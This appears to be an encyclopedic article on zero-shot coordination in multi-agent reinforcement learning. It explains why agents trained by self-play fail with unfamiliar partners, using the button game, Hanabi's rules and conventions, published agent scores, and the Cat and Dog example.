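# Zero-Shot Coordination with Unseen Partners: Hanabi and the Failure of Self-Play Agents to Cooperate with Humans

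## What does it mean to cooperate with an unseen partner?

Zero-shot coordination is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The goal is a training method that produces agents that work well together the first time they meet, even though they trained separately. Agents that learn a cooperative game by playing with copies of themselves can become nearly perfect at it and still fail with other partners, whether people or agents from another run of the same program. Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

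The difficulty appears even in a much smaller game. Two strangers sit in separate rooms and cannot talk. Each has a button A and a button B. If they press the same button, each gets one point. Otherwise, they get nothing.

| | Second player presses A | Second player presses B |
|---|---|---|
| First player presses A | 1 | 0 |
| First player presses B | 0 | 1 |

The payoff matrix [[1,0],[0,1]] has two perfect solutions, in which both players press A or both press B. If each player follows a different solution, they score zero. If the first player presses A with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the expected score is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. A player who tosses a fair coin scores 1/2 on average whatever the other does, and a player who knows nothing about the other cannot guarantee a higher average.

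*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots on a collision course, each of which can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots that practise with their own copies settle on one side at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

### Policies, returns and scores

A policy is a rule that determines an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, from everything it has observed so far. In the button game, the policy is a single number, the probability of pressing A. In a longer game, the policy depends on the agent's history of observations and actions, $\tau_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, and is usually written $\pi(a_t \mid \tau_t)$.

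The standard mathematical model of a team game is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, the possible states of the world, the actions and observations available to each agent, the probabilities that govern state changes and observations, and one reward function for the whole team. At every step, each agent receives its own partial view of the state and chooses an action based only on its own history. The team then receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state.

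The joint return is the total reward a team can expect, often with later rewards counting for slightly less. For two players with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the discount on later rewards. The order of the two policies matters when the seats differ, for example when one player moves first.

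A best response is a policy that scores highest with a given partner $\pi_2$, $\arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_2)$. The best response to someone who always presses A is to press A. Every policy is a best response to a coin-tosser, because they all score 1/2.

Self-play trains both players' policies together to maximize their joint return, then tests them as a pair. Cross-play tests agents from separate training runs together, so neither has played with the other before.

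To measure the difference, a researcher runs the same training program $S$ times, usually changing only the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. Write $\pi_1^{(i)}$ and $\pi_2^{(i)}$ for the two policies from run $i$. Every first-seat policy then plays with every second-seat policy, which fills an $S \times S$ table. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the averages in their current form. The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal and the cross-play score is the mean of everything else:

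$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(\pi_1^{(i)}, \pi_2^{(i)}), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_1^{(i)}, \pi_2^{(j)}).$$

The gap is $\overline{SP} - \overline{XP}$. Suppose three runs of self-play on the button game, of which runs 1 and 2 happen to learn "press A" and run 3 learns "press B":

| | Run 1, second seat | Run 2, second seat | Run 3, second seat |
|---|---|---|---|
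| Run 1, first seat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 2, first seat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 3, first seat | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal averages 1. The six other cells average 2/6, so the cross-play score is 1/3 and the gap is 2/3.

Three runs are too few to estimate the cross-play average reliably. If each run picks its button at random, the true average is 1/2, but three runs can never produce that score because either all three agree and the score is 1, or one differs and the score is 1/3. Real games have a similar problem. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to fall into clusters, and in one variant of their program, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. When every run is paired with every other, a few weak runs affect a large share of the pairings and can make the whole method look worse.

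Agents can have a small gap between their self-play and cross-play scores and still cooperate poorly. In the button game, agents that choose at random score 1/2 with themselves and 1/2 with strangers, a gap of zero. The goal is to maximise the cross-play score, and the gap mainly helps to explain why that score is low.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem under this name in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and showed how much worse agents can do with unfamiliar partners. They trained twelve pairs of agents for two-player Hanabi with one strong self-play method, varying the seed and the neural network's architecture. Agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with partners from other runs.

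### Who is the partner?

Researchers use "unseen partner" for at least three different situations, and a good result in one of them may say little about the others.

The oldest formulation is ad hoc teamwork, which *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) set the formal challenge of building a single agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them can contribute. Its opening example is a cyclist badly hurt in a fall in a foreign park. The bystanders don't all share a language, and they must quickly work out who has a phone and who knows first aid. The artificial equivalents include rescue robots from different countries and old software that nobody can alter any more.

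Stone and colleagues also specified how to compare two agents as ad hoc teammates. The examiner draws a team from a pool of possible teammates, making sure it can reach a minimum score on a task, and replaces one member at random with the first agent. The second agent then takes the same place, and the agent with the higher total score over many repetitions is the better ad hoc teammate. The agents may know the kind of task and the pool, but not which teammates they will join.

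When a teammate's strategy is fixed, Stone and colleagues advise learning it and playing the best response, which may not be obvious. In one of their examples, two players take turns at a slot machine with three arms. The expert knows what each arm pays and may pull any of them. The novice can reach only the two worse arms and always pulls whichever has paid better so far. The team may earn more if the expert gives up a turn on the best arm to show the novice which of the other two to pull.

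The later *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions: no coordination before the task begins, no control over the teammates, and a common objective. Teammates may have other goals as long as these don't conflict with the shared one. Even without prior coordination, the agent may have prior knowledge, such as advice from an expert who has worked with the same teammates. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposes an ad hoc test that allows quite a lot of prior knowledge. The agent first receives records of ten games that its future teammates played among themselves, then plays a single game with them.

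In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues posed it, an agent plays with a partner that was built independently. They imagine several designers working separately, such as car firms whose vehicles will meet in traffic situations that nobody has listed in advance. The designers may agree beforehand on a learning rule, which is a procedure that takes any game and produces a policy, but not on the policy itself. In Treutlein and colleagues' description, each designer trains a whole team with the agreed method and keeps only one member, and the chosen agents then play one episode together. Nobody sees a partner's earlier games. Each policy is fixed after training, but it can still react to what the partner does because it depends on the history of play.

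The partner is also an agent built to work with strangers, which can change the best policy. In one game, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. The best response to a population of self-play agents is to pick at random among the nine, but designers who can agree on a method should all build agents that choose the 0.9 lever.

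How much the designers may agree on was hard to define. Treutlein and colleagues found a loophole in the original rules that let the designers adopt arbitrary code to rank equally good policies and always take the top one. This is optimal under the researchers' formalisation of the rules, but it is a convention fixed in advance, which the problem was supposed to exclude. The researchers propose letting designers share high-level ideas for a method but no code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

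In practice, researchers rarely have agents from independent designers, so they rerun one program with new seeds and treat the resulting agents as if separate teams had built them. Wolski and colleagues tested this shortcut for one training method in one game, a Hanabi alternative called Yokai. Across eleven competent variants of the program, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 points with each other and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, a difference well within the noise. This gives the shortcut some support, but all eleven variants came from one research team and one base algorithm, so they probably differ less than programs from separate teams would.

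Researchers disagree about whether zero-shot coordination is a special case of ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues say it is, while *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) treats it as a separate problem. The term is also used more loosely than before. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that the original definition required partners trained by the same algorithm, but adopts a broader one that includes human players and partners trained by other methods. The partners used to test an agent matter more than the name of the problem. Agents that do well with agents from other runs of the same method may share habits that humans and agents trained differently lack, so *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes ordinary cross-play from cross-play between algorithms.

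A human partner has not agreed to a learning rule and was not produced by a training run. The designer may have recordings of human games, or only the rules. Hu and colleagues point out that if we could accurately predict what a person will do, the problem would reduce to computing a best response. Without such predictions, many researchers train agents against a varied population of artificial partners, hoping to cover the ways in which new human players behave, as *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes it.

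Treutlein and colleagues see zero-shot coordination as another route to the same goal. Independent training represents two people reasoning independently, and the agreed method represents the general approach people share when facing such a problem. This analogy matters because Hu and colleagues use cross-play as an easy proxy for human play, on the grounds that agents that fail with partners from other training runs of the same method are unlikely to succeed with humans. A low cross-play score is therefore a good reason to doubt that agents will cooperate with humans, but a high score is much weaker evidence that they will, since two agents can share an approach that no person would take.

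### Focal points and the ban on labels

People are fairly good at the button game. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) reports asking an informal sample of people to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner they could not talk to. Of those who answered, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn from that sample would match about three times in four, compared with one in two if they tossed coins. When asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City with no place or time arranged, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

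Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option that stands out to both people and that each can expect the other to notice. Both have to find the same clue in the situation they share, because predicting the partner directly doesn't work when the partner is also trying to predict you.

A clue works partly because it is prominent, and Schelling stresses that prominence depends on time, place and who the people are. Grand Central is an example. Many of his respondents were Yale students, and he explained in an interview with the Richmond Fed that most male and female students in New England attended separate colleges in the 1950s, so couples often met in New York. Meeting at the station was no more valuable than meeting anywhere else. Uniqueness also matters. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads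 each picked a different one.

In zero-shot coordination as Hu and colleagues first posed it, the designers cannot use names to coordinate. They know the structure of the game, meaning which actions lead to which observations and rewards, but they have no common labels for any of it. Treutlein and colleagues make this precise by giving each designer a copy of the game with its states, actions and observations renumbered at random. In the button game, the rule "always press button 1" then scores 1/2, the same as every other rule, because one designer's button 1 is the other's button 2 half the time.

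Labels help people coordinate because people share a culture in which "heads" comes before "tails". Agents that learn from scratch have no such culture, and the numbering of actions inside a program is arbitrary. Without the restriction, "take the lowest number" would score perfectly in every matching game, but it would fail with the first partner whose programmer had numbered the actions differently. Agents can still use uniqueness when it comes from the structure of the game, because an option that is the only one of its kind remains so however the options are numbered.

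The ban is a disadvantage with human partners. An agent that ignores the words "heads" and "tails" matches Schelling's respondents half the time, while one that has seen his tally would always say heads and match 86 per cent of them. Some recent work therefore looks for cues that strangers can share. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has agents read where their partner's attention is directed, a signal that a new partner can recover without having been in the same training run. Language models bring the labels back, since they learn about a game from a description in words. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rule that designers may agree on a general method but not on a policy, and treats the wording of the description as something else two agents can use to coordinate.

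## Why is Hanabi used as the test?

Two strangers playing the button game have to match once, but in two-player Hanabi they have to interpret each other's moves for sixty or seventy turns, and the rules let them tell each other very little. A strong team needs a shared understanding of what moves mean beyond their literal content, which strangers may not have.

### The rules

Two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one each in red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each stack runs in order from 1 to 5. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25.

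The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a game for two or three players, and four in a larger game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own.

The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. There must be at least one. This costs a token.
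- **Discard a card.** The team gets a token back and the player draws a new card. Nobody may discard while the team has all eight tokens.
- **Play a card.** If the card is the next one for its stack, it goes there. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. Either way the player draws a new card. Completing a stack also earns a token.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one more turn.

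A careless discard can lose the team several points. Once both green 2s are gone, for example, the green stack can never get past 1, which loses four points. Some shuffles make a perfect score of 25 impossible from the start, such as when all the 1s are at the bottom of the deck, so even ideal play would average slightly less. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives 24.9 as the best known average for players who cheat by looking at their own cards.

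Published Hanabi scores follow two rules. In the official game, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but many earlier studies let it keep the points already made. Foerster and colleagues scored one agent both ways and got 23.92 under the official rule and 24.17 under the lenient one. The difference is small because partners who trained together rarely lose all their lives. It can be much larger for strangers, who often lose all their lives when they misread each other. A pair that stacks 14 cards before its third mistake scores 14 under the lenient rule and zero under the official one. Results with unfamiliar partners are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same rule.

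### Why players have to read intentions

A two-player team that reaches 25 can give at most 29 hints, as Bard and colleagues worked out. The players start with 10 of the 50 cards in hand, which leaves 40 to draw. Every play or discard draws one card, so the deck lasts for exactly 40 plays and discards, and then each player has one last turn. A perfect game needs 25 plays. At most two of them can wait for the last turns, so at least 23 of the first 40 moves that draw a card are plays and at most 17 are discards. Each discard earns a token, and so do the first four completed stacks. The fifth ends the game. With the eight tokens from the start, the total is

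$$8 + 17 + 4 = 29.$$

The same count gives at most 25 hints with three or four players and 22 with five. A team can hint more often if it gives up points. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* that the longest possible game lasts 89 turns. Of those turns, 47 are hints, but in their example the players never put a card on a stack.

It usually takes two hints to identify a card completely, one for its colour and one for its rank. If each hint applied to only one card, identifying 25 cards would take 50 hints. A hint that applies to several cards gives more information at once, but it may not be the hint the team needs. Early in the game, for example, telling a player that four of her cards are blue reveals a lot, but telling another player that he has a 1 gives him a card he can play.

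A move's grounded information is what it reveals by the rules alone. For example, the hint "this card is red" is true even if a teammate picked it at random. Players communicate more than this through conventions, which are shared meanings such as "if I tell you about a single card, play it".

Bard and colleagues show how this works in a four-player game. The players, here called Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, move in that order. The white stack has reached 1 and the yellow stack 2. The red and blue stacks are empty, and both green 2s are in the discard pile. Ben holds the red 1 and a yellow 1. Cleo holds the blue 1, the yellow 3 and a red 2.

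Ana wants Ben to play his red 1. He also holds a yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack already has its 1. If Ana points out his 1s, he can't tell which one to play, so she points to the red 1 and tells him that it is red. Under the rules, it could be any red card. But Ben wonders why Ana spent a token on it when she could have told Cleo about the blue 1, which is ready to play. Most likely, his card is ready too, which would make it the red 1 because the red stack is empty. He plays it. He may also notice that Ana named the colour, although naming the rank is the obvious way to point out a 1, and conclude that he has another 1 that is useless.

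A more advanced move, the finesse, gets two cards onto the stacks for one token. Suppose Ben's red 1 is his newest card and Ana hasn't said anything about it.

1. Ana tells Cleo that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which she can't yet play.
2. Ben moves next. He sees that Cleo will probably take the card for the white 2, the only 2 that would fit at the moment, and lose a life by playing it. He assumes that Ana had a reason. Only Ben moves before Cleo, so he must be holding the card that saves her, a red 1. By custom it is his newest card, and he plays it without having had a hint about it.
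3. Cleo plays her 2. It is safe now whether it is white or red.

If Ben doesn't know the trick, he makes some other move, Cleo plays the red 2 onto an empty stack, and the team loses a life. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi*, a guide for online players, advises agreeing on conventions before playing and warns that a game is doomed if players follow different ones.

People don't need to agree on everything, however. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners start pointing out playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards they have only partly identified. They seem to work out the simpler conventions by asking why a teammate would give a hint. The researchers wanted to test this ability in machines.

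### The Hanabi Challenge

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a benchmark in 2019. By then, programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a program can look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Any equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the same average result against every opponent. A Hanabi strategy has no such guarantee because its score depends on the teammates. Some equilibria in Hanabi also lead to very low scores. For example, if nobody tries to send information and nobody pays attention to hints, no single player gains by starting to do either.

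The researchers released a free program, the Hanabi Learning Environment, which runs each turn of the game in about a tenth of a millisecond. By default, it tracks what past hints have revealed about each card, including what they rule out, so agents don't have to learn to remember it.

The self-play task has a limited version, which caps practice at 100 million turns to encourage methods that learn quickly, and an unlimited version, which allows any amount of computing.

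The ad hoc task pairs a newcomer with one agent from a held-out pool of agents with varied strategies. In games with three or more players, copies of that partner fill the remaining seats, so conflicts between different pool agents can't affect the result. The newcomer studies ten sample games from its partner, plays one game, and then has its memory erased. Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials with each partner, using at least 100 different sets of sample games.

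The samples make this easier than zero-shot coordination because they show the partner's moves being understood correctly. The agents in the 2019 tests didn't use the samples and mostly scored close to zero with unfamiliar partners. Self-play scores were much higher, and researchers brought them close to the maximum within about two years.

### How programs nearly solved self-play

The first strong programs followed rules that people had written. SmartBot tracks what every player can publicly know about each hand. This lets it play a card that its partner doesn't realise it has identified, which saves a hint. It averages 22.99 points with two players.

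The highest early scores came from a trick borrowed from a puzzle about hats. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), a blog post by SmartBot's author, Arthur O'Dwyer, describes the puzzle with ten prisoners in a line. Each sees only the hats in front of him and must call out whether his own has a stripe. The man at the back calls "one" if he sees an odd number of stripes and "zero" if he sees an even number. He has only an even chance of being right about his own hat. The next man can work out his own hat exactly by comparing the call with the number of stripes he sees. Everyone after him can also work out his own hat, so on average 9.5 of the ten call correctly and survive.

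HatBot uses the same idea in five-player Hanabi. The players agree in advance on a procedure that picks the best move for any visible hand. Each hand has four cards, so there are eight possible instructions, numbered 0 to 3 for "play card 1" to "play card 4" and 4 to 7 for "discard card 1" to "discard card 4". The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the four teammates and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8.

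There are also eight kinds of hint, because the player can name a rank or a colour to each of four people. Let 0 to 3 stand for a rank hint to Ben, Cleo, Dan or Eve, and 4 to 7 for a colour hint to the same four. Suppose that Ana sees hands with the numbers 1, 4, 3 and 6. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6, so she tells Dan about a colour. Each teammate adds up the three numbers they can see, subtracts the sum from 6, and adds 8 until the result lies between 0 and 7:

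| Player | Best move | Number | Sum of the other three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Play card 2 | 1 | 13 | 6 − 13 + 8 = 1 |
| Cleo | Discard card 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 − 10 + 8 = 4 |
| Dan | Play card 4 | 3 | 11 | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 |
| Eve | Discard card 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 − 8 + 8 = 6 |

One hint has given four people separate instructions because each listener sees the other three listeners' hands and lacks only the number for their own. This advantage disappears with two players, since there is only one listener. WTFWThat, a program that uses a related code to describe cards instead of recommending moves, averages 24.89 with five players and 19.45 with two. Its near-perfect scores depend on every player knowing the code. A newcomer who took Ana's hint to Dan as advice about Dan's coloured cards would misunderstand it.

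Programs that learned the game from scratch did worse than SmartBot at first. Bard and colleagues tested two of them. Rainbow estimates the future score for each possible move and picks the move with the highest estimate. It scored 20.64 with two players after the 100 million turns allowed in the limited task. The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, or ACHA, adjusts the probabilities of its moves directly. After 20 billion turns it scored 22.73, still slightly below SmartBot. When the researchers trained 50 two-player ACHA agents separately, about a third got stuck below 15 points.

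Part of the difficulty is that learning by trial and error interferes with signalling. An agent has to try random moves to find good ones, but a random move tells its teammates nothing. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the damage. Suppose that an agent has 20 possible moves and picks one at random 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise it gives a certain hint only in a situation that comes up once in a hundred turns. The agent then gives the hint with probability 0.9 + 0.1/20 = 0.905 in that situation and 0.1/20 = 0.005 in any other. A teammate who sees the hint can believe that the situation has come up with probability

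$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.905}{0.01 \times 0.905 + 0.99 \times 0.005} \approx 0.65.$$

Without the random moves, the teammate could be certain.

The Bayesian Action Decoder, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets round this by experimenting with whole rules instead of single moves. Before each turn, a procedure that uses only public information picks a rule, which assigns a move to every set of cards that the acting player might be seeing. All the players can run this procedure and get the same rule, because they share its random numbers. The acting player applies the rule to the cards actually in view. The others then rule out every set of cards $h$ for which the rule would have given a different move from the move $a$ that they saw:

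$$P(h \mid a) \propto \mathbf{1}[\text{rule}(h) = a]\; P(h).$$

Foerster and colleagues' agent scored 23.92 with two players, a record at the time. They estimate that about 40 per cent of the information its players had about their cards came from conventions. One convention was easy to spot: after an agent pointed out red or yellow cards, its partner played its newest card next more than 80 per cent of the time. This is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card, but a stranger would have no reason to guess this meaning from a hint about red or yellow.

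Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder is a solution that needs less computation. During training, each agent still makes random moves, but its teammates also see the move it would otherwise have chosen. After training, the random moves stop, so teammates see the chosen move anyway and no longer need the extra signal. With an added training task of predicting hidden information, the best of 13 runs scored 24.08 with two players. The same program reached 23.96 without the signal or the added task, so most of the improvement on Rainbow and ACHA came from better training in general. The signal made more difference with five players, where it raised the best score from 21.80 to 23.01.

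The next advance came from calculation during the game. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPARTA, a method that starts with a policy all players know, called the blueprint. On its turn, a SPARTA agent lists the hands it might be holding and simulates the rest of the game many times for each possible move, assuming that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. It then makes the move with the highest average score.

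If only one player searches, the others can follow the blueprint. When several agents search, each assuming that the rest follow the blueprint, they play poorly. Two searching players must each be able to tell why the other departed from the blueprint. Each therefore repeats the other's calculation with the same random numbers, for every hand the other might have seen. There can be nearly 10 million such hands at the start of a two-player game, so the agents postpone the work until later moves have narrowed them down. SPARTA scored 24.61 with two players.

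Facebook AI (2019) announced that the program played better than elite humans, based on the judgement of experienced players who had evaluated it. Scores from human games are a weak check on this claim. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released 1,858 two-player games from hanab.live with an average score of 23.37. None scored below 13, so the collection probably leaves out games that players lost by running out of lives. Bard and colleagues also noticed that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

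Later records barely improve on SPARTA. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) briefly retrained the agent's network during play and scored 24.62 with two players. SPARTA scored 24.61 from the same blueprint, a difference smaller than the margin of error. To tell the methods apart, they made the game harder by cutting the hint tokens from eight to two. Their method then led 23.76 to 23.67. Grooten and colleagues listed the best results for each number of players in March 2022. Dizdarević and colleagues still cited 24.61 as the mark for self-play in 2025.

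| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| Simplified Action Decoder, better of two versions | 24.08 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Best with search, March 2022 | 24.62 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

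In the last row, the two-player record comes from a learned policy, and the other three come from WTFWThat with SPARTA added. All four depend on players sharing every detail of a policy or code, which strangers can't do.

### Overcooked

The other common test is Overcooked, a simplified version of a cooking video game. Two cooks on a small grid carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and take it to a serving counter. The team earns points for each soup it delivers before time runs out. Some kitchens are so narrow that the cooks block each other, and in others a counter separates them, so one has to pass ingredients to the other.

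In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, including what the other is carrying and whether the soup is ready. Hidden information therefore matters much less than in Hanabi, and the cooks have little reason to develop a code. They still have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. If they meet in a corridor and each has learned to expect the other to step aside, both get stuck. This problem is closer to that of the robots that must swerve left or right than to a finesse in Hanabi, and a method that handles it well may not help an agent work out what a "red" hint means. A later version, OvercookedV2, hides some of the information.

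## Why do agents trained by self-play fail with strangers?

Self-play has produced superhuman chess and Go programs that didn't need to practise against the opponents they beat. Agents that learn Hanabi the same way can fail with almost everyone they haven't trained with. This is because half of one solution to Hanabi may not work with half of another, as it would in chess or Go.

### Opponents are interchangeable but partners are not

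Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose training runs A and B find different equilibria of such a game, $(x_A, y_A)$ and $(x_B, y_B)$. Let $u$ be player $x$'s expected payoff, which player $y$ wants to minimize.

Now let $x_B$ play against $y_A$, a stranger. The best response to $y_A$ is $x_A$, so $x_B$ can't get more than $x_A$ would. The best response to $x_B$ is $y_B$, so $y_A$ can't hold $x_B$ to less than $y_B$ would. Therefore

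$$u(x_B, y_B) \le u(x_B, y_A) \le u(x_A, y_A).$$

Playing $x_A$ against $y_B$ gives the same chain with the letters swapped, so all four values are equal. Each agent therefore has the same expected payoff against a stranger as against its training opponent. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, states that, in general, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. *Student of Games* (2021) adds that combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium.

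Arbitrary habits are therefore harmless in these games. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a second rock button that did the same as the first. An agent from one training run might always play rock with the first button, and an agent from another run with the second. They still break even against each other as long as both play rock, paper and scissors equally often.

In a team game, both players want the shared return $J$ to be high. It is still true that $x_B$ can't do better with $y_A$ than $x_A$ would. But $y_B$ is now the partner that gets the most out of $x_B$, which reverses the other inequality:

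$$J(x_B, y_A) \le \min\{J(x_A, y_A),\; J(x_B, y_B)\}.$$

A mixed team can never beat either original team, and there is no limit to how much worse it can do. In the button game, both trained teams score 1 and the mixed team scores 0. When your partner misunderstands your hint in Hanabi, you both lose a life, whereas in chess you may well benefit if your opponent misunderstands your move.

Players who have trained separately need to know which of several equally good joint moves each partner will pick. This is easy to miss when a team is treated as one agent that chooses everybody's moves, because a central planner doesn't need that information. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating a team this way gives the right best score but leaves out which of those moves each player will pick.

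The zero-sum result is about equilibria, which self-play doesn't always find. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, self-play has been proven to find one in zero-sum games with no hidden information. In poker or Hanabi, training can cycle through strategies without reaching an equilibrium. But Hanabi agents can fail with strangers even when training has gone well and they play almost perfectly with their own partners.

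### The Cat and Dog game

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to isolate the problem. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which it is. Alice can signal to him by leaving a light off or turning it on, without losing any points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game for a small reward.

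| Alice's move | Bob's reply | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the light on or off | Guesses correctly | +10 |
| Sets the light on or off | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Sets the light on or off | Declines to guess | +0.5 |
| Removes the wall | Sees the pet and names it | +10 − 5 = +5 |
| Ends the game | None | +1 |

The light has no meaning of its own, so "on" could stand for a dog and "off" for a cat, or the other way round. A team that shares either code always scores 10, the maximum. If Alice uses one code and Bob the other, he always guesses wrong and they score −10.

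Suppose that a fraction $p$ of training runs learn "on means dog" and the rest learn the opposite. Two runs drawn at random from a large population share a code with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so their average score is

$$10\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] - 10 \cdot 2p(1-p) = 10(2p-1)^2.$$

If training runs split evenly between the two codes, the average score is 0. Removing the wall scores 5 with any sensible partner. Signalling with the light beats that only if $(2p-1)^2 > 1/2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that learn the more common code, so at least 85 per cent of runs must learn the same one. There is no reason to expect that much agreement, because nothing in the game favours either code.

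In the experiment, Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play and matched every Alice with every Bob. About half of these pairings scored +10, and the others scored −10.

Bob could protect the team by declining to guess. If the chance that Alice shares his code is $q$, guessing is worth $10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$ on average, which is more than the 0.5 he gets for declining only when $q$ is above 0.525. With a complete stranger, $q$ is 0.5, so he should decline. But a Bob trained by self-play has only played with one Alice, who always used his code, so he has learned to guess every time.

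Self-play finds the right answer by its own standard, because 10 is more than 5. Removing the wall is better only if Alice might play with a different Bob, which never happens during training.

### How a convention forms

In Hanabi, agents develop much more elaborate codes from small accidents. Two untrained agents start with random settings in their neural networks, so their moves are almost, but not completely, random. The following example uses invented numbers to show the process.

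Suppose that the second player's newest card is playable 30 per cent of the time. By chance, the first player gives a red hint on 12 per cent of turns when that card is playable and on 8 per cent when it isn't. After a red hint, the probability that the newest card is playable is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.12}{0.3 \times 0.12 + 0.7 \times 0.08} \approx 0.39.$$

Playing the newest card after a red hint works slightly more often than usual, so the second player learns to do it more. Red hints now tend to earn a point when the newest card is playable and lose a life when it isn't. The first player therefore learns to give them, say, 40 per cent of the time when the card is playable and 2 per cent when it isn't. The probability that the newest card is playable after a red hint rises to 0.90, and a pattern that began by accident is now a rule. In another run, the accident might involve yellow hints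 or the oldest card, and the same process would lead to a different rule.

Once two agents have settled on a convention, it is hard to abandon because both would have to change at once. Bard and colleagues explain that the value of a signal in Hanabi depends on every other situation in which a player would send it. If two agents use red hints to mean "play your newest card" and only one starts using them for something else, its partner keeps playing the newest card and the team loses lives.

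The agents can then build on the rule. Suppose that "red" reliably means "play your newest card". If a player gets this hint and does something else, its partner can infer that the other move was more urgent. Hu and colleagues give this as an example of a convention that depends on an earlier one. The absence of a hint can also carry information. If a partner always points out when your newest card is playable, getting no hint suggests that it isn't. Each added convention helps the agents that trained together, but a new partner may misunderstand it.

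### What mixed Hanabi teams score

Bard and colleagues ran the first large test in the Hanabi Challenge. They took the ten best of their separately trained ACHA agents and their best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 two-player games. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but far less with each other, and some scored essentially zero with every other agent. The pattern was the same in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another. These tests used the official scoring rule, so scores this low mean that most teams probably lost all their lives.

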